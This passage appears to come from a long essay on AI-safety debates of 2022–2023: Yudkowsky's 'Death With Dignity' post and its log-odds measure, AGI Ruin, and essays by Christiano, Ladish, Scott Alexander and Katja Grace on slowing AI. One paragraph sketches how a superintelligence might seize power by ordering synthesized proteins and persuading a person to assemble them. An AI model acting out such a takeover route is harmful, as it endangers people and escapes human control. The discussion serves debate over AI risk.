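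He had a few ideas for experiments, though he called them stupid. He still wanted secrecy, even after a secret programme had failed. The experiments would have required a large closed project that published nothing and was staffed by people he could trust, and he didn't know how to set one up.

### Dignity, in bits

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He opened by saying it was obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

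The rest of the post is mostly about how to keep working if you believe that. People who care about an outcome often do nothing if they see no decent chance of bringing it about. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short summary by another LessWrong writer, describes three responses to this problem. You could change your psychology so that hopelessness doesn't stop you, but few people can. You could persuade yourself that some plan is likely to work, but a false belief tends to distort related beliefs and lead to bad predictions and silly decisions. Or you could change your goal. Yudkowsky did this, replacing survival with improving the odds of survival, and he called each improvement dignity.

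*Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a rationalist speech for the winter solstice from Secular Solstice, repeats one of his examples. In it, people make a heroic effort to build something that might have warned of a dangerous AI, but it fails because the newest system stores its numbers in a slightly different format. Everyone still dies, but with more dignity than if nobody had tried.

Yudkowsky defined the unit exactly. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, the odds of survival are *p*/(1 − *p*), and a project's dignity is the amount it adds to their logarithm. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and doubling the odds is worth one bit:

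dignity = log₂(new odds ÷ old odds).

Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% changes the odds from 1:99 to 2:98, which makes them 2.02 times as good and adds about 1.01 bits. Going from 50% to 51% also adds one percentage point, but it makes the odds only 1.04 times as good and adds about 0.06 bits.

| Chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.002% | 0.001 | 1.00 |
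| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.00 |

Near the bottom of the scale, each doubling of humanity's chance of survival is worth about one bit, however small the chance is to begin with. This makes the measure motivating, because gaining one bit sounds like an achievement, while doubling the chance "from 0% to 0%", as Yudkowsky put it, sounds pointless. Bits also add up, so if the chance of survival is one in a thousand, ten independent projects worth one bit each would raise it to about even. Yudkowsky admitted that with enough bits humanity wouldn't die at all, but he told readers not to get their hopes up.

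The measure also helps with a difficulty in his verdict on OpenAI. The launch can't have taken many percentage points from a chance that was already tiny, but it could have taken many bits. A fall from 1% to 0.1% is less than one percentage point but about 3.3 bits. Whether such a fall counts as trashing humanity's chances depends on which scale matters.

One of the commenters who tested this compared a fixed 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss between a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance. The coin toss gives humanity a 0.55% chance overall, so anyone who simply wants people to survive should take it. But its average log odds equal those of a fixed 0.32% chance, so someone maximising dignity would turn it down. Such a person might even prefer not to learn which of the two chances humanity had, since knowing would lower the expected score.

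A defender replied with an analogy from gambling. Someone who expects to bet many times shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money and a 49% chance of ruin, even though the bet is favourable on average. They should stake a small fraction each time and let the winnings compound. By the same reasoning, log odds are a good guide if any improvement in humanity's chances will come from many modest contributions, and if nobody expects an opportunity to gain twenty percentage points at once. The defender held that the long-run aim is still to maximise the plain probability of survival. Dignity is then a rule of thumb for when that probability is low, and the OpenAI launch, on Yudkowsky's own assumptions, has to be judged by how many percentage points it changed that probability.

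### Comfortable assumptions and desperate schemes

Another commenter noticed that the measure changes what an uncertain person should work on. In an invented example, someone thinks it 90% likely that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, and 10% likely that Yudkowsky is wrong and the chance is 50%. They can add one bit in either situation but not both. Adding it in the first raises the overall chance of survival by about 0.09 percentage points, and adding it in the second raises it by about 1.7 points, some eighteen times as much. Someone who cared about survival would therefore work on plans that help if Yudkowsky is wrong, but someone counting bits would not have this reason to, because a bit counts the same whatever the starting chance.

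Yudkowsky distrusted this sort of reasoning. In his view, people tell themselves that they have to assume something convenient because otherwise everyone is dead anyway. Then they make another such assumption, and soon they are working in a world that doesn't exist, where they can't benefit from any real good luck. The commenter's argument holds if a person makes only one assumption and estimates its probability honestly. But if the work depends on three independent assumptions, each with a one in ten chance of being true, it has a one in a thousand chance of being relevant, and people who need hope are unlikely to count their assumptions honestly.

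He was also worried about what desperate people might do, and some readers soon gave him reason to be. One wrote that a cornered rat should always fight, and asked about long shots that people had previously rejected as too risky. Another could imagine a third world war being a great thing, because the two sides would destroy each other's data centres and chip factories. The last was ready to break ordinary moral rules to improve the odds by one in 100,000.

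The post's defenders answered that people who estimate such tiny gains often get the direction wrong, let alone the size. They argued that a war might delay AI by some years, but that unethical schemes would meanwhile ruin the reputation of those who were gathering resources and watching for a real opening. One asked whether the plan was really to do the bad thing and then have almost everybody die even if it worked. This argument from consequences works against schemes that are both monstrous and hopeless, but it is weaker against a mildly dishonest scheme with a fair chance of success.

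Yudkowsky also argued for honesty. He thought it more dignified to discuss the danger plainly, even if some people overheard and did unhelpful things, and he suspected that people in any world that survives would have talked about it. A MIRI colleague thought one of the post's main targets was the habit of saying false things for strategic reasons.

### Which part was the joke

Because the post appeared on April Fool's Day, readers wanted to know how much of it Yudkowsky meant. He addressed the date in the sixth question of the Q&A that ended the post, but his answer left people more confused. The colleague then wrote a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed and endorsed.

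According to the clarification, only the title and the sixth answer were jokes. The title was a joke because believing that you will probably lose isn't a strategy, and the sixth answer was one because Yudkowsky half pretended in it that everything else was a joke. The rest was his honest view, put no more extravagantly than usual. The clarification also distinguished Yudkowsky's position from MIRI's. The largest group among MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their say in decisions, thought success very unlikely, but the institute was still trying to reduce the risk and didn't require its researchers to share the pessimism or the framing.

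The researchers disagreed widely. In a survey the colleague had run about a year before, five people at MIRI put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The sample was very small, and the most hopeful or most pessimistic researchers may not have replied, but even the most pessimistic answer left humanity a 2% chance. The colleague would have been shocked if Yudkowsky had meant anything as low as one in a billion by "0%". Others thought he should be taken at his word. TIME did, writing that he had "admitted defeat" and that this was no April Fool's joke. Since he defined dignity as an improvement in the odds, he can't have meant that nothing could improve them, and "too small to be worth writing down" is the more natural reading.

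The clarification includes some history relevant to OpenAI. In 2014 Soares had apparently put the chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5%. He raised his estimate of success to more than 10% after the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, and lowered it again when the political situation got worse. So Soares, like Yudkowsky, his colleague at MIRI, remembered a cooperative moment that was later lost. However, this is one colleague's memory reported by another, and Soares also lost hope because some of the key people turned out to be less impressive than he had thought.

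### Failure or harm?

Yudkowsky conceded in the post that MIRI had not solved alignment, but credited it with at least knowing that it hadn't. In a discussion some months later, the same colleague said that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past research had failed, and that they had no new direction promising enough to spend their own time on. Some of the work was producing results, but too slowly to matter.

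This is a frank admission for a research institute, but only of failure, not of harm. By the post's own measure, a project that fails adds no bits, while one that does harm subtracts some. Yudkowsky had applied the harsher test, whether they had done harm, to Musk and everybody else involved in OpenAI's launch, but here he judged MIRI only on whether it had failed. He didn't ask whether two decades of warnings had drawn people into building what he was warning about.

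Some of Yudkowsky's readers came closer to the question than he did. One argued that without him far fewer people would have become convinced of the problem. Another thought he was extremely skilled at capturing attention but terrible at getting people to do what he wanted, so he kept attracting people to a subject and then watching them do something else with it. The same commenter called Sam Altman an absolute genius at getting people to do what he wants. If this commenter is right about Yudkowsky, his influence and his failure are linked. But the attention he attracted also produced most of the people who were working on alignment, so it is unclear whether it did more harm than good.

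In June 2022 Yudkowsky published the reasons for his pessimism as a long numbered list, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. One LessWrong reader had seen a private draft of such a list by April and would have given up several months of life to read it. In the list, Yudkowsky wrote that he thought human scientists could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He compared the problem to the early history of neural networks, when researchers spent decades using a complicated and fragile component called the sigmoid before they found that a much simpler one worked better. With a dangerous AGI, scientists would have to succeed on the first critical try, before anyone had found the simple solutions.

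He also described how a superintelligence might win. It could email DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribe or persuade somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker, producing a tiny factory that can build more advanced machinery. He offered this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, assuming that a more intelligent mind would think of something better.

Toward the end of the list he turned to the field of AI safety, which did not seem to him remotely productive on the problems that would kill everyone. In his view, most of its members were working on problems where they could appear to succeed, and no one had a plan. He took it as a bad sign that, after so many years, he was still the person who had to write the list. He had made more or less the same charge in the conversations of 2021. In this list he blamed safety researchers for failing to stop the disaster,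 but not for hastening it.

Christiano replied that month in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed with much of Yudkowsky's post, including that AI systems might well permanently disempower humanity and that many safety projects weren't making progress on the main difficulties. He disagreed about how much people could learn beforehand, arguing that although humanity may get only one critical try, researchers can still experiment on weaker systems, watch them go wrong, and use AI to help with the research. He thought Yudkowsky was much more confident in his conclusions than his arguments justified. He also didn't particularly fault others for not having written such a list, because he regarded it more as teaching or rhetoric than as a research contribution.

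They disagree mainly about whether failures in weak systems resemble the failures that would matter in strong ones. If so, the field can improve by ordinary trial and error, and its record up to 2022 is a poor guide to its future. Otherwise, success on today's systems may be falsely reassuring. Opinion has since moved some way toward Christiano's view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article itself disagrees with such optimism, arguing that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

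### "Play to your outs"

Many readers accepted, or at least didn't dispute, the probabilities but objected to the post's mood. In one of the best-received replies, a reader refused, in obscene terms, to adopt dying well as a goal, whatever the odds, because it felt like giving up and would make them fight less hard. Another reader said the post had brought them to tears. People who had followed MIRI's work complained that Yudkowsky seemed to dismiss nearly every other approach to alignment without saying what the people pursuing them should do instead, and that some of them felt "hung out to dry".

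The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish offered the fullest alternative in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He agreed that humanity might be losing badly and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but he objected to the name "Death with Dignity". A search for "dying with dignity" brings up terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and he didn't find this inspiring. He preferred a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will lose by trying to limit the damage. It is better to work out which cards could still win the game, the "outs", and play as if one of them will come, knowing that it probably won't.

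Ladish insisted that his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and that only the attitude differed. His critics doubted that strategy and attitude could be separated so neatly. They pointed out that a Magic player knows every card in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so someone who plays to the only out they can think of may wreck others they haven't noticed. One critic added that it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few people pursuing harmful plans could outweigh everyone pursuing good ones. Ladish answered that people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as his example. The example offers limited reassurance, because Aum still killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

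Ladish had a stronger point about motivation. The day before, a leading alignment researcher had told him that hearing Yudkowsky repeatedly say every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. Ladish valued Yudkowsky's skill at finding flaws in plans, but he thought the larger danger was that people would stop making plans. A phrase that drives away good researchers lowers humanity's log odds of survival, which is how the post measures dignity.

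The post didn't have that effect on everyone. One reader wrote that the post, along with reading about alignment proposals that wouldn't work, had made them realise nobody knew what to do and finally convinced them to try to solve the problem themselves. Another said it had led them to reorient their life quite radically. A climate activist who had seen colleagues become too depressed to act said that their movement had learned to treat burnout as a solvable problem, and that the kind of hope that keeps people working doesn't depend on optimism.

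## Scott Alexander on why safety advocates stayed friendly with the labs, 2022

In 2022, few people in AI safety treated the staff of OpenAI and DeepMind as enemies, though someone who believed Yudkowsky's odds might have. Safety advocates worked alongside them, steered graduates towards jobs at the labs and went to the same parties. Scott Alexander, who had objected to OpenAI's openness within a week of its launch, tried to explain this friendliness in his August 2022 essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the newsletter that replaced his earlier blog.

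### The same parties

The essay, also released as a recording (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), opens by imagining a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists socialise together. Exxon and Shell do "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace and the Sierra Club do "fossil fuel safety", and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Alexander thought AI safety worked like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, which he called the two biggest capabilities companies.

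Alexander could see a case for safety advocates staying friendly with the labs, since people who build aeroplanes also try to stop them from crashing. But many people in AI safety believed that a misaligned AI could end the world, that nobody yet knew how to align AI, and that the best hope was to delay superintelligence until somebody did. Helping to advance AI seemed to conflict with that plan.

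Alexander considered whether AI safety advocates should copy the environmentalists. He ruled out anything violent or illegal, which he thought would instantly cost the movement all its support. That left milder options, such as showing a little disapproval when a friend went into capabilities research instead of getting excited about their new project. Advocates could also campaign for regulation, either because they trusted the government to regulate wisely or because they expected it to hamstring the industry by accident. He noted that Europe's ban on genetically modified crops and America's restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries.

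Readers of his posts on AI safety asked him about this more than about anything else.

### What a pessimist would do

Alexander cited a LessWrong post from April 2022, "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like", as an example of someone raising the question. Its pseudonymous author, lc, compared AI with Iran's nuclear programme. Israel builds missile defences in case Iran gets the bomb, but it also tries to prevent that. It gets its allies to impose sanctions, sabotages facilities and tries to persuade Iranian scientists to defect. lc argued that telling an Israeli strategist that Iran will get the bomb eventually would not be very persuasive, because each day of delay is another day that everyone in Israel gets to live.

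In this analogy, alignment research is the missile defence. Many LessWrong readers thought AGI would be far worse than an Iranian bomb and had little hope that alignment research would succeed. Yet lc had learned informally that trying to talk DeepMind's researchers out of their work was close to taboo. To lc, people who had given their lives to preventing a catastrophe seemed to prefer lying down and dying. lc thought that the more pessimistic you are about alignment, the more time you should spend on delaying AGI. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, a LessWrong post from around the same time, contains a related complaint that MIRI could have told everyone else to try something different, even if its own staff were best suited to alignment.

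lc had already tried persuasion once, on EleutherAI, a nonprofit collective that released large language models of the kind OpenAI kept to itself. Its members shared rationalist jokes in their chat server and largely agreed that AGI was dangerous. lc went into their alignment channel, told them in effect that they were hastening everyone's death, and argued politely with several of them for about an hour. Some conceded that one of their technical posts had been a bad idea, and some admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing cool results, however dangerous. Soon afterwards the group started using its models for alignment research.

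This is thin evidence, because EleutherAI had already hinted that it would take these steps and lc had no idea whether the conversation had helped. A commenter warned that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind or OpenAI did not share EleutherAI's beliefs and would react badly to the same opening. lc wanted somebody to found an institution that could test different approaches, talk to people more than once and help them find other careers.

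Most objections in the comments were practical. Commenters argued that a researcher accused by a stranger of hastening the apocalypse would probably ignore the next person who raised the subject, even if that person had better arguments. They also argued that the researchers most likely to quit were the ones most worried about alignment, so a successful campaign could leave AGI to the people who worried least. lc answered that private worries matter little if someone is speeding up AGI anyway, and that nobody would leave Iran's moderate nuclear scientists in place to keep an eye on the radicals. Another reader cited the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, whose models predict that sanctions destroy the opposition to nuclear weapons inside Iran. If AI companies respond the same way, outside pressure would weaken the employees it was meant to encourage.

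lc's plan also assumed that progress depended on a few exceptional people at a few laboratories. lc accepted that if it became common knowledge that AGI could be had for somewhere between one and ten billion dollars, delaying tactics probably wouldn't work.

Commenters disagreed about whether the idea was really taboo. One had been discussing it with people on and off for five years and thought they took it seriously. Another felt a wordless inhibition against even thinking about it, as they had when a shop clerk asked why they were buying so many tins of food early in the Covid pandemic. The post became very popular, which led one reader to wonder whether the consensus against such campaigns had ever been real.

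### Alexander's reasons

Alexander begins his answer with history that makes the friendship look worse. He says supporters of AI safety started the best capabilities companies for safety reasons. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Hassabis had talked about pausing near the end so that the world's best mathematicians could study the systems. Alexander guessed that DeepMind had hoped to gather the talent in one place, where careful people could take their time checking everything.

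OpenAI couldn't give that justification, because its creation had probably started a race with DeepMind, and Alexander still hadn't worked out what its founders were thinking. Altman had cited asteroids as a danger that AI might help avert. Alexander compared the two risks using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of extinction from an asteroid at 0.0001% per century and the risk from building AI too fast at 10%, a hundred thousand times higher. Former OpenAI safety researchers then founded Anthropic as a more careful alternative and raised $580 million, mostly from rationalists and effective altruists. Alexander thought Anthropic, too, would probably eventually build the thing it had warned about.

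Members of the movement declined to fight the AI companies, and even kept founding them and leading the investment in them. Alexander said this more bluntly than Yudkowsky ever had, but when he asked what could be done about it in 2022, his answer favoured the companies.

Alexander's main argument was that a shaming campaign would do the most damage to the companies that could be shamed, which at the time meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to firms just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce, that cared less about safety. He asked whether readers would rather OpenAI got superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook got it in 2044. He thought OpenAI would probably try whatever half-finished safety methods existed by then, even at some expense, whereas Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible.

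Alexander made those dates up, and he noticed that different dates might reverse the answer. Let *m* be the chance that a workable safety method exists when superintelligence arrives, and *u* the chance that whoever builds it uses the method. The chance that things go well is roughly *m* × *u*. The percentages below are also invented.

| Who builds it, and when | *m* | *u* | *m* × *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
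| Careful company, 2040 | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Careless company, 2044 | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Careful company, 2030 | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Careless company, 2060 | 60% | 40% | 24% |

In this example, a thirty-year delay makes up for a careless builder, but a four-year delay doesn't. Alexander himself suggested 2030 and 2060 as alternative dates, and thought the extra decades might produce methods so thorough that even sceptics would adopt them. His argument therefore depends on how long a delay the activists could win, which he didn't try to estimate.

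Regulation could in principle slow Facebook along with everyone else. Alexander imagined a coalition for it made up of campaigners for algorithmic fairness, conservatives hostile to big tech, trade unions and civil libertarians worried about surveillance. Or the big companies might support rules that let only three of them research AGI, very slowly, much as large drug companies are comfortable with a regulator that crushes smaller competitors. As "sort of" a libertarian he hated this, but he would accept it if nothing else worked. He also suggested government-backed safety standards and limits on using people's writing as training data.

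None of this would bind China, so Alexander added a third possibility, in which China gets superintelligence in 2048. An agreement with China sounded very hard to him, but when he said so to AI policy people, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

Some of his readers drew a more aggressive conclusion. One argued that anyone who accepts the Bay Area's view of AI risk should speed up AI research there as much as possible, because every year of lead over China would give another year to work on safety. Another reader gave China no chance of building AGI even with unlimited funding, and someone replied with a link to a publicly downloadable model from Tsinghua University that they considered better than GPT-3. A different reader doubted that legislators could write the rule at all. An inspector can check a laboratory for radioactive material, but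 in 2022 nobody knew where to draw the line between a dangerous AI system and a handy search tool.

Alexander also thought safety advocates benefited from the friendship. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models, and he thought these teams did good work and weren't just for show. Safety research also needed recruits. Most potential recruits were students, academics and open-source programmers, who were neutral or mildly positive about safety and generally liked AI research. If the movement attacked that research, they might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a hostile faction out to destroy their way of life. The companies might also agree to stopgaps. He knew of a team trying to get them to adopt a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and the companies were listening. He thought the case for turning on them was pretty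 slim.

Open Philanthropy made a similar bet when it took its seat on OpenAI's board, and Benjamin Hoffman's objection to that deal applies here, since the companies gain recruits and an endorsement from the advocates' friendship. Alexander counted what the advocates would lose by a quarrel but not what the companies would lose. His reasons for expecting restraint later were also weak, since they rested largely on Hassabis sometimes saying that he might slow down near the end.

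Alexander didn't claim anyone had a better strategy ready. When he asked people working on AI policy what the plan was, they told him somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be a secret.

### Is AI like oil?

The most direct reply was another LessWrong post, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, which argued that Alexander had missed the simplest explanation. Unlike oil companies and most environmentalists, safety and capabilities researchers mostly want the same thing, a technological utopia that AGI will help to build, but they disagree about how hard AGI will be to align.

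Alexander's post divides environmentalists into those who want less economic activity, those who want plenty of energy from sources other than fossil fuels, and a smaller group who accept that the world will go on burning fossil fuels and work on cleaner coal and pipelines that don't leak. He compares AI safety researchers to the people working on pipelines. Nobody would be surprised to meet a pipeline safety expert at an oil industry party, or to hear that one had founded a fracking company.

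This explains why worried people keep founding companies like OpenAI, which Alexander's reasons don't. The race and the need for access may explain only why a worried person stays polite to OpenAI. The writer wanted to see more people who want space travel and cures for disease but refuse to accept that AGI is inevitable, and who ask whether it would be safer to work on those goals directly.

Other readers questioned the comparison with oil companies because of timing. The economy already runs on fossil fuels, so giving them up is slow and expensive. Genetically modified crops were new when governments restricted them, so hardly anybody had to give anything up. AI in 2022 was more like the crops, which makes Alexander's examples of successful regulation more encouraging than his oil company comparison.

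One commenter on the containment post had used climate change to argue for friendliness. Governments find it hard to cut emissions even though climate scientists are nearly unanimous, and it would be much harder if climatology didn't exist and the only recognised experts on the effects of oil were petroleum engineers and executives. The commenter had thought AI was in that position, so the sensible course was to win over the industry's own experts and not to call for bans yet. By April 2022 the commenter had given this up, partly because their median estimate for AGI had moved from about 2040 to about 2030, which left less time to persuade the industry.

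### Alexander in March 2023

People soon began to cite *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* as a case against slowing AI. In September 2022 Alexander linked to an interview with the researcher Katja Grace that was billed as a rebuttal of him. Grace gave her own answers that December in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Alexander wasn't sure that she disagreed with him, because he had meant his essay as an overview of different opinions. By March 2023 he was more exasperated. In *Open Thread 268* he told readers who were using him as an authority, "Please don't do this!" and wrote of slowing AI, "I'm not against it." He explained that every few weeks somebody had written an essay saying that people should slow AI down, without specifics, and everyone had agreed but nothing had happened. He had wanted to get past that stage, but people kept writing the same essay and blamed him for the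 inaction.

The misreading is easy to understand, because Alexander called the case for hostility "pretty slim" in the essay, and that takes a side whether or not he meant to.

Earlier that month he had published *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a response to a statement in which OpenAI promised to become more careful as its systems became more powerful. Alexander again used an oil company as a comparison, this time as a villain. He imagined ExxonMobil announcing that it had consulted the leading environmentalists and would do everything they asked once climate change became a real threat. The imagined announcement included no apology for the past and no plan to stop drilling in the meantime.

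Alexander considered the reply that global warming does harm at every step, while AI is harmless until it reaches some dangerous level. Critics answered that harmless chatbots "burn timeline", using up the years left for learning to control AI. Over the previous year, the forecast for superintelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from around 2043 to 2031. This cut alignment researchers' time from twenty years to eight, although Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.

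He then reconstructed the best case for OpenAI's speed. If the careful companies are two years ahead, pausing now would give researchers two more years to study how to stop chatbots from saying rude words, while keeping the lead and pausing just before AI becomes dangerous would give them two years with the systems that matter. Fast research now might also use up the easy improvements, so that any later jump from slightly to vastly superhuman AI would need enormous new computers, which take time to build and which people would notice. And an early fright from a fairly weak AI might give governments five years to respond instead of five months.

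Alexander doubted all of it, mostly because nobody seemed able to keep a lead. Within months of OpenAI's language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones, and unknown start-ups soon matched its image generator. Alignment researchers told him they already had plenty of work to do on existing systems. The plan also required companies to give up profits for safety just when their lead was most valuable.

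This weakens his argument from the previous August. He had assumed that Facebook's arrival date was more or less independent of OpenAI's, so slowing OpenAI would give Facebook the lead. But if Facebook was following OpenAI, slowing OpenAI would slow Facebook too. His points about access and recruitment still hold, because they don't depend on who is ahead.

Alexander was also much angrier about OpenAI's founding in 2015. He recalled that alignment people in the early 2010s had wanted above all to avoid a race. DeepMind was the first big AI company, so they planned to let it work slowly and without hype. Then Musk founded OpenAI and "murdered that plan, mutilated the corpse, and danced on its grave." Alexander's charge is close to Yudkowsky's but more specific about what OpenAI destroyed, which was an understanding that others would leave DeepMind alone. A reader quoted the passage as saying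 that *everyone* had wanted to avoid a race and asked who "everyone" was, since it certainly wasn't Nvidia, the big technology companies or academia. The essay now reads "all the alignment people", so Alexander apparently narrowed the claim. The narrower claim is believable, but it describes the hopes of a small group that had no power to hold anyone to them.

Akash shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*. A former climate activist who had once organised a protest outside Exxon's offices recognised the situation it described. The activist pointed out that the leading companies had all grown out of AI safety, and that ChatGPT had drawn in billions from people who would otherwise never have looked at AI. A professor at Peking University had just told a Chinese political conference that the country must go all in to beat America to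 AGI. If ChatGPT helped to prompt speeches like that, the careful companies were encouraging the competition that was supposed to justify their speed. The activist concluded that, "counterfactuals and uncertainties aside", the AI safety community had created the AGI race. This sets aside the hardest part of the question, which is whether the race would have happened without that community.

Alexander also questioned his own judgement in the essay. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, had collapsed in November 2022. Alexander said nobody had known about the fraud, but everybody had known that the company had a reputation for sketchy, cutthroat behaviour, and its people were likeable and said the right things. He wished he had been warier of Bankman-Fried, whom he was "predisposed to like" because Bankman-Fried had said nice things about his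 blog. He was now in the same situation with Sam Altman of OpenAI. His 2022 essay hadn't listed liking the people at the labs among the reasons for the alliance.

Even so, Alexander ended by recommending that safety advocates thank OpenAI. The company had offered to "destroy the world a bit less", and he thought they should accept, help make its promises firmer and prepare for it to break them. He picked out a clause in OpenAI's charter that commits the company to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that rival succeeding within two years. Alexander asked who would judge the odds and decide which rivals counted as careful. He left himself a reminder in the text, dated 1 March 2024, to check whether any of it had produced results.

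## Katja Grace's case that slowing AI had been dismissed too quickly, 2022

Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. For months in 2022 she talked with people who thought AI might kill everyone, and she collected their many reasons for not trying to slow it down. In December she disputed most of those reasons in "Let's think about slowing down AI", a long essay that AI Impacts published. Scott Alexander's reasons came first on her list.

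Grace was much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. In surveys of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5–10% chance that AI would cause human extinction, and she wrote that about half of the respondents were more worried than she was. She tentatively guessed that people should slow AI down, but she was close to undecided. Yudkowsky had accused OpenAI's founders of doing harm, but Grace's complaint was that the people around her had rejected the idea of slowing AI down with hardly any thought.

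### What counts as slowing down

Grace used "slowing AI" to mean much more than a ban. Progress could slow overall, for example because funding fell. People and money could move from risky projects, such as very large models, to safer ones. Or researchers could halt a category of work until they were confident it was safe, and the halt might be permanent if the work never became safe.

Grace thought many people pictured terrorism or an impossible world treaty when they heard "slow down AI", and understandably stopped thinking about it. Most of her examples were more ordinary. Worried people could try to persuade researchers, funders and chip makers to stop pushing AI forward, and laboratories could publish less. A journal could check a result, record who found it first, and announce only that the discovery existed. In the 1940s the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues arranged something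 similar to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

One commenter objected that Grace's list was too mixed to support her essay's title. Laboratories were already doing some of the things on it, and the commenter would have used "slowing down" only for things that reduce the rate at which AI capabilities improve. The commenter thought holding back products barely qualified, because investment in the best models didn't yet depend much on selling them, but allowed that this might change. It soon did, as the success of ChatGPT, which had come out three weeks before Grace's essay, drew in billions of dollars. A slower release would therefore probably have slowed research too.

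### A double standard

Grace began with a mock conversation in which some people fear that AI might kill everyone, so they set out to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness. After fifteen years they find this hard and give up. Somebody suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, and they reply that this would involve coordinating many people, and that they aren't delusional.

Grace argued that people in AI safety responded to enormous obstacles in alignment with enthusiasm for enormous efforts, but treated the first obstacle to coordination as proof that it wouldn't work. MIRI's history fits this pattern. If Yudkowsky had taken the same attitude to alignment, she wrote, he would have noticed the difficulties in 2005 and given up. She compared the attitude to that of a friend who is invited to the beach and replies that a package is coming, that it might be windy and that their jacket needs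 washing.

It is defensible to hold alignment research and a slowdown to different standards, because one brilliant team could in principle solve alignment, while a slowdown fails if a single capable developer ignores it. Yudkowsky had written in *AGI Ruin* that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. But a safe design has nearly the same weakness, since it protects nobody from a developer who doesn't use it. MIRI's answer had been an ambitious plan in which the first careful project would use its AI to end the danger for everyone. By December 2022, MIRI had already admitted that its own alignment programme had failed.

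Grace also thought people had too grand an idea of coordination, which doesn't always need a treaty. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, for example, because it would be weird, even though plenty of people find them prettier than modern ones. One alignment researcher recalled suggesting to Yudkowsky in July 2021 that they make capabilities work embarrassing, and being told that human psychology doesn't work that way. The researcher later disagreed, because genetically engineering people is already embarrassing, and human nature didn't make that inevitable.

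Grace had never had trouble discussing the dangers of AI with strangers. A makeup artist had ranted to her about advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago had excitedly agreed with her. She suspected that the people who could not be persuaded were mostly intellectuals who lived near the AI safety community and competed with it for status. Her anecdotes are weak evidence that ordinary people could be persuaded, and one reader reported that their own friends and family thought they were crazy.

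Events have mostly favoured Grace on this point. The open letter of March 2023 drew support for a pause from far beyond her circle, and a LessWrong member who later reviewed her essay said that slowing AI had become a much more common goal around the time it appeared. But the reviewer disliked the arguments that had caught on, about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation, because they would condemn a large share of all technology. Grace had expected confused opposition and didn't much mind it. She argued that people need to understand a thing to make it work but not to obstruct it, so even ignorant regulators could slow AI down.

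She also guessed, though she admitted having little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown. This was doubtful even in 2022, because Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all discussed the danger since at least 2015 and had built AI anyway.

### Technologies that people held back

Much of the resistance to slowing AI came from a belief that if a technology is possible and profitable, somebody will build it. Grace answered with a list of valuable technologies that she thought people had slowed or abandoned because of worries about safety or ethics:

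- **Medicine.** American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- **Genetics.** The first scientists to combine DNA from different organisms organised a moratorium on their own work, then agreed at the Asilomar conference to prohibit certain experiments.
- **Human reproduction.** Countries barely pursue cloning or genetic modification of people, apparently without any explicit agreement between them. China imprisoned a man who had edited the genes of babies.
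- **Energy and climate.** She named nuclear power, fracking and geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate.

The list also included recreational drugs, genetically modified food, and nuclear and biological weapons. She added that even technologies nobody opposes can take a long time to be developed. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She concluded that economic forces are weaker than people think.

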